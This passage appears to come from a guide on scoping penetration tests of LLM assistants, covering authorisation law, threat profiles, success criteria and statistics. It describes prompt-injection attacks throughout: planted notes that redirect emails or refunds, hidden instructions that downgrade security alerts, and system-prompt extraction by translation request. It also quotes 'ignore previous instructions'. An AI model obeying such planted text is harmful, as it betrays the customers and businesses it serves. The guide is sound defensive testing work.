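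The decision makes it harder to prosecute someone merely for using a language model in a way the provider's policy forbids. But it may not protect a tester whose prompt retrieves another customer's order, because that record is off limits to the tester's account. The Court also left open whether a contract or policy can put part of a computer off limits, or whether only a technical barrier can.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy reduces the risk for careful testers, but it does not change the law, bind state prosecutors, or prevent a company from suing.

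Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is closer to the PTES rule. Section 1 makes it an offence to make a computer perform any function in order to gain access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Under section 17, access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control that kind of access or has consent from someone who is. A client's consent is therefore valid only for access that the client is entitled to control.

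Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about whether the act will impair it. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, so a tester who floods a supplier's service or corrupts its data could face a more serious charge than one who only reads data.

The wording of section 1 arguably covers indirect prompt injection. A tester who plants a document for an assistant to read makes a computer perform a function without ever logging in to the system that the assistant then uses. If the planted instruction led the shop's assistant to access the courier's records, the shop's consent would not cover the courier's system. The tester's knowledge would be important, and an email from the shop confirming that it had the courier's consent would be useful evidence.

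The 1990 Act contained no general defence for good-faith research. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government wanted to add one. A tester who has consent from everyone entitled to give it does not need that defence.

There are also tests that nobody can authorise. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* notes that US law makes it illegal to red-team models with child sexual abuse material, even simulated material. A client therefore cannot get assurance about such content by adding it to the scope.

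### The arrests in Iowa

A well-known dispute over authority began on the night of 11 September 2019, when Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of the testing firm Coalfire entered the Dallas County courthouse in Adel, Iowa, and set off an alarm. The state's court administration had hired Coalfire to test its security, and the two men showed officers a letter of authorisation. The sheriff arrested them anyway, arguing that the courthouse belonged to the county and the state could not authorise anyone to break into it.

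Prosecutors charged both Coalfire testers with burglary and possession of burglary tools, later reduced the charges to trespass, and dropped the case in January 2020. State court officials, who were Coalfire's client, said they had not expected the test to include forced entry. They had authorised a test of a building that another authority controlled, and they disagreed with the testers about what the permission allowed.

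A shop commissioning a test of its LLM assistant might authorise attacks on "the assistant and everything it connects to", although a payment company owns one of the connected systems. The shop's managers might also expect only a few rude prompts, while the tester plans to plant documents and trigger refunds. A letter that names each system, its owner and the permitted kinds of attack makes both mistakes less likely.

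### What safe harbours cover

A safe harbour is an organisation's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith. AWS, for example, promises not to sue or report researchers who follow its policy, and to make it known that they acted in good faith if someone else sues. Under that policy, researchers must do only what is needed to demonstrate a flaw, stop if they encounter user data, and report a potential security concern within 72 hours. Microsoft also offers a safe harbour linked to its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws.

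AI companies have been slower to protect people who test how models behave. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect them from losing their accounts. The technical one matters because a researcher without an account can't continue the work, even if nobody sues.

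Their study covered models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the same work, described the companies' practices as "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome". Researchers could wait for access programmes that did not respond, or test without approval and risk losing their accounts. Those models are now old and companies have since revised their policies, so the findings are better evidence of why researchers wanted safe harbours than of what any company offers today.

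Longpre and colleagues were concerned with independent research, in which the tester has no contract with anybody. A client that hires a tester can authorise attacks on its own application, so the tester needs no safe harbour for those attacks. A provider's safe harbour becomes useful if the test uncovers a flaw in the provider's service, such as a way out of the shop's tenant.

Even then, AWS's promise binds only AWS. It does not cover attacks on other AWS customers, and AWS says it cannot authorise research on a third party's infrastructure. AWS can also suspend the accounts of people whose research it does not consider good-faith. A safe harbour also does not release the tester from the contract with the client. If the shop has excluded a system, that system stays out of scope even if the provider is willing to accept reports about it.

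A standard non-disclosure agreement might also forbid the tester to report flaws to Microsoft or AWS. Microsoft wants to hear about a flaw in its services immediately, and AWS's safe harbour allows 72 hours. The contract should therefore let the tester report flaws in a supplier's service to that supplier, after telling the client and removing the client's data.

### Who should sign what

The client should collect its suppliers' permissions before it signs the Permission to Test. Otherwise the client may promise access that it cannot give.

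| Party | What the tester needs from it | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Signature of a senior manager with authority over the application, and of any sister company that owns part of it | Permission to Test naming the firm, systems, accounts, dates and kinds of attack |
| Testing firm | Signature of a manager who can bind the firm | Rules of engagement, with the suppliers' rules attached |
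| Cloud host | Usually no signature, but approval for red-team exercises on AWS and a contract clause for attacks on Google's filters | Dated copy of the published rules, and any approval |
| Model provider | Written exception if the tester will try to defeat the provider's own safeguards | The exception or contract clause, naming the testing firm |
| Intermediary, such as OpenRouter | Prior approval where its terms demand it | The approval |
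| Owner of a connected service | Written consent, unless published rules already allow the test | The consent, and the name of a security contact |
| People whose data may appear | No signature | Data-processing contract between client and tester |

Any reference to a provider's published rules needs a date because providers change them. New policies from both OpenAI and Anthropic took effect in November 2026. A client that agreed a scope in October for testing in December should have checked the rules again.

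The client should also state in writing that it has authority over each system on its list, and agree to cover the tester's costs if that turns out to be wrong. This promise helps the tester recover money but does not protect them from arrest, so the tester should still check who owns each system.

Customers cannot realistically give signed permission, and many would never know about the test. Under European and British data-protection law, the client remains responsible for its customers' data, and a tester who handles that data on the client's behalf needs a written contract governing how it is handled. The model's host may also keep a copy. AWS stores all Bedrock traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days for most AWS customers, and its staff may review messages that its software flags. Testing with invented customer records keeps real people's details out of that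 stored traffic.

If an outside firm monitors the shop's systems for attacks and the shop wants to measure that firm's response, PTES accepts that the firm should not be told about the test in advance. The shop must still notify the firm if the tester will attack equipment or services that the firm owns.

Some suppliers will refuse or fail to reply before the start date. In either case, the tester doesn't have permission and should replace the supplier's system with a realistic substitute or leave it out of the test. If the courier doesn't answer, for example, the shop can build a dummy tracking service that returns data about invented parcels. The tester can then check whether a malicious delivery note changes a refund without sending anything to the courier.

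## Which attackers should the test imitate?

How serious a weakness is depends on who can exploit it. A flaw that makes the shop's assistant refund the wrong order is urgent if any visitor can trigger it by typing a sentence, but much less risky if only the developer who writes the system prompt can. The client and tester should therefore agree which threat actors, or kinds of attacker, the test will imitate.

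### Access, knowledge, resources and goal

A threat actor's profile should state what the attacker can reach, what they know, what they can spend and what they want.

NIST (2025) divides attackers' access into four capabilities in its taxonomy of attacks on generative AI. Query access means sending prompts to the model. Resource control means changing documents or web pages that the model will read. Training data control means altering the examples a model learns from, and model control means altering the model itself. A customer of the shop has query access, and the courier whose delivery notes the assistant reads has resource control. The other two capabilities matter mainly to clients that train or host their own model.

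An attacker's knowledge of the system can range from almost nothing to everything. The outsider in *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), for example, uses only public, documented interfaces and cannot see the model's weights, source code, training data or internal infrastructure.

An attacker's resources, including time, money, accounts and the number of attempts, are easy to leave out of a profile but can change the test result. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an automated attacker refined its attacks in rounds against an agent that worked with customer records. Its success rate rose from about 37% in the first round to over 85% within three, and approached 100% after ten. If the client assumes a customer will try once and the tester assumes one will try all weekend, they could reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant.

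NIST sorts attackers' goals into disrupting a service, making it work against its purpose, obtaining private information, and getting around the owner's restrictions on use. A scope should be more specific. For example, a shop might describe a customer who wants the refund for someone else's order and has one ordinary account, a free weekend, a commercial chatbot to help write prompts, and no knowledge of the system prompt.

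The profile also limits what counts as a finding. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) argues that an attack is valid only if the stated attacker could carry it out. Changing the model's weights is a valid attack for someone who has broken into the client's model storage, but not for someone with only a customer's access.

### Five profiles for one assistant

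These five profiles cover most of the ways into an assistant like the shop's.

| Threat actor | Entry point | Likely victim | Starting access for the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user | Public chat window, API or mobile app | The client | The public address or app, with no account |
| Logged-in customer | The same interfaces after login, and file uploads | Another customer | Two ordinary accounts holding invented orders |
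| Outsider who writes content | An email, review, web page or document that the assistant reads | The user whose request makes the assistant read it | A public route for posting or sending content, and no login |
| Supplier of a tool or data source | The tool's description and results, or a data feed | Every customer whose request uses the tool, and the client | Control of a dummy version of the supplier's service |
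| Insider | Staff tools, the document store, the system prompt or logs | The client and its customers | The normal account of one named job |

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes an attacker much like the anonymous user, who may know which family of models the application uses but not its hidden prompts. This attacker can attempt jailbreaks, try to extract the system prompt, or run up the client's bill with expensive requests. For the shop, the tester should also check that the refund tool does nothing when nobody has logged in. If there is a mobile app, the scope should let the tester reverse-engineer it, because *LLM in the Middle* (2025) lists attackers who search an app on their own device for the keys it uses to reach the model.

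The logged-in customer resembles the "malicious tenant" of *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), an authorised user who tries to reach data belonging to other users of the same system. The tester needs two accounts so that one can attack the other without exposing a real customer's data. Both should have the lowest normal privileges, because reading a customer's order from a staff account may only show that staff can read orders.

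An outsider can attack an assistant without using it, by writing content that the assistant reads. In *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026), this attacker can write an email, a support ticket or a note in a customer record, but does not control the user's request, the system prompt, the code or the model. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to email an account summary to the account's owner. The attacker has planted a note claiming that such summaries now go to a different address, and the assistant sends the summary to the attacker.

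Without a protective filter, such attacks succeeded between 32% and 81% of the time across eight models. Dingeto and Leeney work for StackOne Technologies and present their own filter alongside the benchmark. They also used one of the tested models to select the scenarios, so they treat the absolute rates as upper bounds. The results still justify including this attacker when an assistant reads text from outsiders and can act on it.

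To imitate this outsider, the tester needs a second person or account to play the innocent user and make ordinary requests, such as asking where a parcel is. A tester who writes both the planted text and the question can easily word the question so that the attack works. OWASP AI Exchange similarly recommends planting attacks in documents that realistic queries are likely to retrieve, including some that rank low in the results.

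A supplier can do more than this outsider. If the courier runs an MCP server, it controls the tool's description as well as its results, and it sees whatever the assistant sends to it. The courier may be dishonest or may have been hacked, but the shop's assistant receives the same malicious data in both cases. The tester can therefore imitate both with one dummy server, without attacking the courier.

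The scope should name the insider's job, because a support worker who edits help articles and a developer who edits the system prompt can do very different damage. The client should choose the job and give the tester its normal account. The insider in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) has to evade code review, data audits and access restrictions, so the insider test examines those controls as much as the assistant. The same test covers an outsider who has stolen an employee's password. For stolen database credentials, OWASP AI Exchange suggests giving the tester read access to the vector store and having them try to reconstruct the original documents from the numbers that represent them.

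Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that one attacker may fit several profiles. Someone might begin as an ordinary user, plant instructions on a public page, wait for the assistant to read them, and use the result to gain more access. The scope should specify whether the tester may combine profiles.

A client with a small budget doesn't need all five. The shop should probably start with the logged-in customer and the outsider, because its assistant handles other people's orders, reads delivery notes and can pay out money. Neither needs special access, so there are many more potential attackers of these kinds than dishonest developers.

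### The confused deputy

David C's idea of the model as a deputy that outsiders can trick into misusing its authority comes from the older confused deputy problem. Hardy (1988) named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* after an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

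Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using when it opened a file. Nobody had stolen a password, and the operating system had correctly checked the compiler's permissions.

The shop's assistant has the same problem. It acts for the customer, but its refund tool may use the shop's account. It also reads text from people who have given it no authority, such as a courier's driver. If a delivery note contains an instruction to refund the order to another card, the assistant may follow it using the shop's authority.

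Limiting the assistant to a short list of tools does not solve this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes deciding which tools a model may use from deciding whether it may make a particular call. The first decision might allow refunds in general, while the second would check the order, amount and destination of a specific refund.

Mellafe Zuvic examined the code of three products for building agents: LangChain (with LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three restricted which tools the model could use, but none checked by default whether the values in a call were authorised. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain carried out a call that changed the payout account to an attacker's. Developers can add this check, so the tester should find out whether the client's developers did.

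The confused deputy also explains why the user is sometimes the victim. NIST notes that an indirect injection often harms the application's main user. A customer who asks where her parcel is may lose her refund to whoever wrote the delivery note. The request would be logged under her account, so blocking suspicious users might lock her out without stopping the attacker.

David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A tester can check this by asking, for each source of text, what its author could do without the assistant. For example, a courier may report a delivery but cannot order a refund, so if a delivery note can trigger a refund, the assistant has given the courier extra power.

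### What Microsoft's red team learned

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe how Microsoft's AI Red Team models an attack. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Its ontology, or set of categories for describing an attack, has five parts:

- **System:** the model or application under test
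- **Actor:** the person the team imitates
- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** the stages of the attack, the methods used and the steps for reproducing it, with names from the MITRE ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues where possible
- **Weakness:** the flaw that makes the attack possible
- **Impact:** the resulting harm

In one example, the system is an assistant that summarises email and the actor is a scammer. The scammer sends a message with a hidden instruction for the assistant to show a malicious link. The weakness is the model's difficulty in separating instructions from data, and the impact might be stolen data or malware on the victim's computer.

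The team starts with impact, which comes last in the ontology, and works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. The shop could likewise start with a wrongful refund and list everyone who might cause one. The ontology has no separate entry for the actor's knowledge or resources, so a client who uses it should add both.

The team also imitates benign users who cause a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker does. In one operation, the team examined how a chatbot responded to people in distress. In another, it looked for stereotypes in an image generator by requesting scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without stating anyone's gender. It sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand.

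Allahbakhsh and colleagues would not count failures triggered by benign users as penetration, because their definition requires an adversary. The disagreement is mostly about what to call the test, since a shop would want to know either way if an innocent customer could receive someone else's refund. A security scope can include benign users where an ordinary request might expose data or move money. The report should label these findings separately, because a fix that blocks hostile prompts may not help an innocent user.

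Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Researchers can calculate an effective attack from a model's internal numbers, but this takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. The team often succeeded with handwritten prompts. One model usually refused to produce illegal content when asked in text, but often complied when the team placed the instructions on top of an image. The team thinks real attackers rarely use computationally demanding methods because simpler ones still work.

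The most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in several parts of a system. In one operation, the team used prompts in less common languages to discover the names of internal functions. It then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. In another operation, an outdated video-processing component let an attacker upload a malicious file and potentially reach internal resources without tricking the model.

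These lessons describe practice up to late 2024, before agents were common. Microsoft published a list of agent failures in *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), based partly on its own red teaming. Microsoft (2026) revised the list after another year of operations and reported that the findings had confirmed some predictions and falsified others. The revision added seven types of failure, starting with attacks through plugins, MCP servers and other outside components. None of the five case studies in the 2025 paper imitates a supplier, so a client who relied on that paper alone could easily leave suppliers out of the test.

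In later work, Dingeto and Leeney avoided crude commands such as "ignore previous instructions" because leading models now resist them reasonably well. Their successful attacks looked like routine business notes, which take more thought to write but still need no access to the model's internals.

Automation is also making it easier for attackers to keep trying. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI set against an AI-run vending machine in its own office. The attacker had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, but incomplete knowledge of the underlying model and software. It achieved all three of its malicious objectives. Few criminals will have an equivalent of GPT-Red, but anyone writing an attacker profile today should assume that even an amateur has a capable chatbot to suggest and revise attacks.

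### How much should the tester know?

The client still has to decide whether to give the tester the system prompt and design documents. NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind, because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. White-box attacks show how well a system withstands the worst case. A client with a limited budget usually can't afford to test both thoroughly.

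A black-box test shows what an outsider can find out, and whether anyone notices the attempt. David C expects attackers to need several tries to perfect an attack, so failed tool calls could give the client an early warning. A tester who has read the design documents may succeed on the first try, without any failed calls. If the client mainly wants to know whether its staff would detect an attack, giving the tester the documents could spoil the test.

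However, secrecy gives less protection than many clients expect. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60% of system prompts from some combinations of models and datasets. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to treat prompts as settings that an attacker may recover, and to keep secrets out of them. The first step of the Microsoft team's three-step attack was to discover function names, which a design document would probably have listed. If the shop pays for ten days of testing and the tester spends four of them finding such details, six remain for the refund tool. If the tester then finds nothing wrong, they may not have reached the right function.

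Most clients should choose a grey-box test, in which the tester reads the documents but has only the chosen attacker's access. For each successful attack, the tester should record any inside information it relied on and check whether the attacker could have obtained it. Suppose the system prompt for a shop's assistant contains a code that approves large refunds, and the tester uses it. If the tester can also get the assistant to reveal the code in chat, a customer could carry out the attack. If not, the tester has shown only that someone who already knows the code can use it, though the shop should still remove it from the prompt.

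A client that wants both kinds of evidence should start with the black-box test, because the tester cannot forget the documents after reading them. The shop might allow two days without documents and eight with them. If the tester seems to extract the system prompt in the first two days, the shop should compare the extracted text with the real prompt, since a model can generate a convincing fake.

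## What counts as a successful attack?

A conventional penetration tester usually proves an attack by showing the access they gained, such as control of a server, an administrator's account or a file the attacker should not be able to open. The client and tester seldom argue about this evidence, because the system's permissions already define what was off limits.

An attack on the shop's assistant may produce no such evidence, because the assistant can issue a wrong refund without exceeding its permissions. The client and tester therefore need to agree beforehand on success criteria, the observable results that make an attack count as successful.

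### A definition based on behaviour

Allahbakhsh and colleagues define penetration of an AI system as the feasible induction of AI-governed behaviour that violates an operational objective under an explicit threat model. Induction is feasible if the attacker could take every step it requires, such as writing a delivery note that the assistant will read. The threat model describes the attacker's access and limits. AI-governed behaviour is anything observable that a learned model helped to produce, such as a reply, a ranking or a tool call. An operational objective is an outcome the system should preserve even under attack, such as refunding only the customer who paid.

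Their main example is a hypothetical assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts watch an organisation's systems for attacks. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up threat reports, recommends a severity level for each incident and can start standard response procedures. Destructive actions need a person's approval. The objective is that no serious incident is downgraded, closed or left unescalated without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.

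The attacker is an outsider with no login and no access to the system prompt or model. But an intruder leaves behind text, such as file names, email headers and web addresses, which the assistant reads when it investigates. The attacker hides an instruction in this text to treat related alerts as false alarms. If the assistant follows it, a serious incident falls below the threshold for escalation and the analysts may not look at it in time, which defeats the assistant's purpose.

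To test this, the tester first runs the alert without the planted text and confirms that the assistant recommends escalation. The tester then plants the text through a route the attacker could use and runs the same alert several times. For each run, the tester records the model and prompt versions, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and the final state of the incident ticket. Allahbakhsh and colleagues consider "the model was fooled" too vague to be a finding. The tester should report who could plant the text, what the assistant did as a result, which objective failed and how often.

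They also list the behaviours that would count as failures, including downgrading the incident below the threshold, leaving evidence of an intrusion out of the summary, and recommending closure despite such evidence. A badly worded summary would not count.

This list is stricter than the objective. If the assistant recommends closing an incident and the analyst refuses, nobody has closed an incident without confirmation, but the recommendation still counts as a failure. The stricter standard is reasonable because an analyst's approval offers little protection if the assistant has left out the evidence. But some clients will want to know whether the analysts would catch the mistake, so the parties should decide whether an attack succeeds when it produces a bad recommendation or only when it leads to a bad outcome. Testing for a bad outcome requires real analysts who do not know which alerts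 are part of the test.

### Who sets the objectives?

Under this definition, the result of a test depends heavily on the wording of the objectives. If the shop's only objective is to prevent unapproved refunds above £500, an attacker who steals £400 a hundred times has not violated it. If the objective is that the assistant should be "trustworthy", almost any odd reply could count. Narrow objectives benefit a client who needs a clean report, and broad ones benefit a tester who wants an impressive list of findings. Allahbakhsh and colleagues accept that objectives depend on context and partly on values, and treat the problem of specifying them as unsolved.

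To set the objectives, the shop could start from the rules it already applies to its staff. It presumably tells employees whose orders they may refund and up to what amount, and the assistant should not be able to do anything an employee is not allowed to do. The manager who signs the Permission to Test can approve the objectives at the same time. The tester should still be free to report harmful behaviour that no objective covers, because the client may not have thought of it.

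The definition also fits some ordinary attacks badly. Allahbakhsh and colleagues intend it to include conventional penetration, but someone who copies the customer database through a flaw in the web server has not induced any AI-governed behaviour. A scope should therefore add behavioural criteria to the conventional ones.

### When is a bad answer only an error?

Language models make mistakes without an attacker's help, so a mistake counts as a successful attack only if an attacker induced it. The run without planted text helps show whether the attack caused the mistake, but a single run isn't enough. Suppose the assistant refunds the wrong order in 3 of 100 ordinary conversations, and in 4 of 100 when the delivery note contains an attack. The shop has a serious problem, but there is little evidence that the attack made it worse. The tester should run the test without the attack about as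 many times as with it.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues sort results into five outcomes:

- confirmed penetration
- conditional penetration, which needs particular settings or permissions
- behavioural susceptibility, in which an attacker changes the behaviour without violating an objective
- model failure with no feasible attack behind it
- no penetration observed in the scenarios tested

Behavioural susceptibility is a useful category for results that testers might otherwise exaggerate or discard. If a delivery note can make the shop's assistant answer in rhyme, nobody has lost anything. But the note's author can evidently give the assistant instructions, and that ability could become dangerous when the shop adds another tool.

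### Canaries

A good criterion lets two people read the same record and reach the same verdict. For leaks, the simplest method is to plant a canary, which is a harmless marker such as a fake secret. If the canary appears where it should not, that proves a leak.

In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested 363 models from OpenRouter's catalogue as of 6 October 2026, in a project called Nevan. Each model received a system prompt that contained a canary (a random 16-character code) and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to persuade each model to disclose the code.

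Nevan's threat model is short enough to adapt for a scope document. The defender writes the system prompt and runs the surrounding application, but cannot alter the model. The attacker can send any message, change language or technique, and react to refusals, but learns about the code only from the model's replies. The attack succeeds when the exact code appears in a reply.

The agent obtained the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 82%. Another 17 were unsuitable for the test, for instance because they did not produce text. The agent failed with the remaining 50, which included many of the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but it succeeded with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. The most successful technique was asking the model to translate the instructions into French, which worked on 116 models. The researchers tried French first and then concentrated on the models where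 it had failed, so this count does not show that French is more effective than other languages.

Each success shows that a model followed a user's request over its system prompt at least once. The researchers did not repeat the attacks to measure how reliably they worked, and the models had no tools or documents, so the 82% does not estimate how many real products would leak customer data.

Nevan's canary was well designed. Each of its 16 characters could be any of 62, so a model had practically no chance of producing the code by luck. The researchers' software also hid the code from the attacking agent. If the tester's own prompt had contained the canary, finding it in a reply would not have proved a leak. The shop could improve on the design by planting a different canary in each place, such as the system prompt, a test customer's record and a staff document, so that the tester would know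 where a leak came from.

However, exact matching can miss leaks. MiMo v2.6 Pro disclosed part of the code, but the attack still counted as a failure. Testers should also search for fragments, reversed text and common encodings, and the criterion should specify how much of the canary has to appear.

What the canary appears to be may matter too. As Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point out, the same 16 characters pose a different risk if the prompt describes them as the key to a customer database, and a model might be more or less likely to reveal them. If the shop is worried about customers' addresses, it should plant a realistic fake address.

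### Recorded tool calls

To determine whether an attack caused an action, the tester needs the application's logs as well as the conversation, because an assistant may announce a refund without calling the refund tool, or issue one without mentioning it.

Every scenario in AgentRedBench, Dingeto and Leeney's benchmark in which outsiders plant text in workplace software, must include success criteria. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to answer urgent emails, and the attack succeeds if the assistant sends its answer to the attacker's address instead of the original sender's. In another, the assistant writes to the right person, but the attack succeeds if the message includes an invented audit code that the attacker planted. Each criterion depends on a specific address, link or piece of text, so nobody has to judge whether the assistant did roughly what the attacker intended.

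A separate field defines success at the user's legitimate task. This is valuable for a retest because an assistant that refused every request would resist all attacks but be useless.

The benchmark contains 215 scenarios across 24 services, including Gmail and Salesforce. An attacking model writes new text for each run and has up to five attempts, revising the text after each failure. Success rates against the eight models tested ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. Sonnet was unusual, since the next lowest rate was 64%, for GPT-5.4-nano. All eight models are now older than the leading ones.

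These rates also depend on what Dingeto and Leeney counted. They included partial successes, in which the attack worked but some required sign of it was missing. In 14 Sonnet scenarios, the attacking model never produced a usable attack. Dingeto and Leeney exclude these scenarios from the total in one place and count them as failed attacks in another. Sonnet's rate is 32% with them and about 34% without. The difference is small here but could matter in a short test, so the scope should define what counts as an attempt.

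The wording of the innocent user's request matters even more. When the user had explicitly limited the task, for example to updating only a description, attacks that tried to make the assistant change an extra field or use an extra tool succeeded at most 2% of the time. Real customers seldom write such careful instructions, so the scope should include realistic examples of innocent users' requests.

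The shop's criteria might look like this:

| Objective | The attack succeeds if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the buyer can obtain a refund | Customer A is logged in and the test payment system refunds customer B's order to A's card | Tool-call log and payment record |
| Customers cannot see each other's details | A fake street name that exists only in B's record appears in a reply to A | Conversation, searched for the name and its variants |
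| Delivery notes cannot direct the assistant | A customer asks where a parcel is and the reply contains a link planted in the note | Conversation and retrieval log |
| Refunds above £100 need staff approval | The test payment system pays a larger refund with no approval on record | Payment and approval records |

The refund criteria depend on the payment record because the shop's software may block a bad request from the model. A blocked request does not meet them, but the tester should still report it as behavioural susceptibility because it shows that the attack influenced the model and that only the software's check prevented a loss.

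### When another model judges the result

Some criteria need judgement, such as whether a summary leaves out important evidence. A large test can produce thousands of conversations, so testers may use a language model to judge them. The model can make mistakes or favour output from its own model family. Its input also includes the attacker's text, which may contain instructions that influence its verdict. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues advise against making a model the sole judge of anything consequential.

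Dingeto and Leeney used Claude Haiku 4.5 as both attacker and judge, then had GPT-5.4 judge 178 of the same attempts. The two models agreed in 92% of cases on whether the attack had at least partly succeeded. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 found a partial success where Haiku had found none, so Haiku doesn't seem to have overrated its own attacks. Still, changing the judge would have raised the success rate in this sample from 52% to 56%. Two models can also agree and both be wrong, so this comparison is weaker evidence than human review.

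A tester should use canaries and logs wherever they can show whether an attack succeeded, and use a model to judge only the remaining cases. A person should read every attack that the model marks as a success, because a false one would mislead the client. A person should also read a random sample of those marked as failures, since otherwise nobody would notice the successful attacks that the model missed.

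### How many tries are enough?

Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, an attack that fails once may succeed later. Let *p* be the chance that one try succeeds, and suppose that *p* stays the same and that no try affects another. The chance that all of *k* tries fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If an attack has a 2% chance of working on each try, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has a 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who tries the attack only once will probably miss the vulnerability.

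The same reasoning shows how much a series of failures proves. If all *n* tries fail, the tester usually looks for the largest *p* that would still give a 5% chance of that result, by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. When *n* is fairly large, the answer is close to 3/*n*. This approximation of the 95% upper bound on the success rate is called the rule of three. After 300 failures, an attack might still succeed up to about 1% of the time.

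The table combines the two formulas. Its last column shows an attacker's chance of succeeding within 100 tries if the true rate were at the upper bound.

| Tries, all failed | Upper bound on success rate | Chance of a success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Most clients won't pay for 3,000 tries at every attack, so they should reserve long runs for the outcomes they fear most. A check in ordinary software may be cheaper than proving that the model almost never fails. If a shop's payment system rejects every refund to the wrong customer, the shop doesn't need to know whether the model requests such a refund 1% or 0.1% of the time.

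When an attack succeeds, the tester should repeat it to estimate how reliable it is. A small number of tries gives only a rough estimate. For example, five successes in 20 tries is a rate of 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 47%. The report should therefore give the number of tries as well as the percentage.

These calculations also require the tries to be independent. The tester should start a new conversation each time, clear any saved memory and keep the configuration fixed. If the application's temperature setting makes the model's answers almost identical, repeating one prompt 300 times gives little more information than sending it once. The tester would learn more by varying the wording.

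### Attackers who adapt

The formula can badly overestimate success when a tester applies an average rate to a mixture of attacks. When Dingeto and Leeney tested this in 96 scenarios against Claude Haiku 4.5, a single attempt succeeded in 55% of them. If every scenario had the same 55% chance on each try, three tries would succeed in about 91%, but sending the same text up to three times succeeded in only 69%. Some scenarios were probably easy and others nearly impossible, so repetition helped less than it would have if all had been equally difficult.

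Real attackers can also learn from failure, which makes the tries dependent. A refusal may show which word triggered a filter, and the next attempt can avoid it. The chance of success then changes from one try to the next, and the rule of three no longer gives a valid upper bound on it. Three hundred failures of one prompt are weak evidence that a different prompt, written after reading the refusals, will also fail.

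In the same 96 scenarios, an attacker that revised its text after each failure succeeded in 77%, 8 percentage points more than repetition. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 points worse to 21 points better, so the experiment can't show that adaptation helped.

Nevan provides stronger evidence that new ideas matter. After the researchers had used their prepared techniques and some from the literature, 110 of the models they could test had still not revealed the code. The agent then worked alone for about five and a half hours, devised further attacks and succeeded against 59 of the 110. A test that ended before this stage would have recorded all 110 as resistant. But when the researcher and agent then held about 2,700 more conversations, mostly with the remaining models, they obtained only one more code.

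The scope should state how many different attacks the tester will try, how often the tester will repeat each one, and how long the tester may spend revising attacks that fail. It should also state what attack success rate the client will accept. For an irreversible action, such as a payment to a stranger, one confirmed success should require a repair, because an attacker can try again. The client might accept a success rate of several per cent for attacks that produce an off-topic joke.

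### Rating severity

Clients usually want a severity rating for each finding to know what to fix first. The standard method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a vulnerability from 0 to 10 based on how hard it is to exploit and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0 scores harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. This suits the shop, where a flaw in the assistant does its damage in the payment system.

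CVSS works less well for some attacks through language models. *SkillVetBench* (2026) reports average CVSS 4.0 scores for flaws in "skills", which are add-on packages for AI agents. Prompt injection averaged 3.57 and data exposure 1.84, both in the low-severity range (below 4.0). *SkillVetBench* argues that such scores miss ways a skill's instructions can lead an agent to send data out. Its alternative uses a language model as judge, which has the weaknesses described above.

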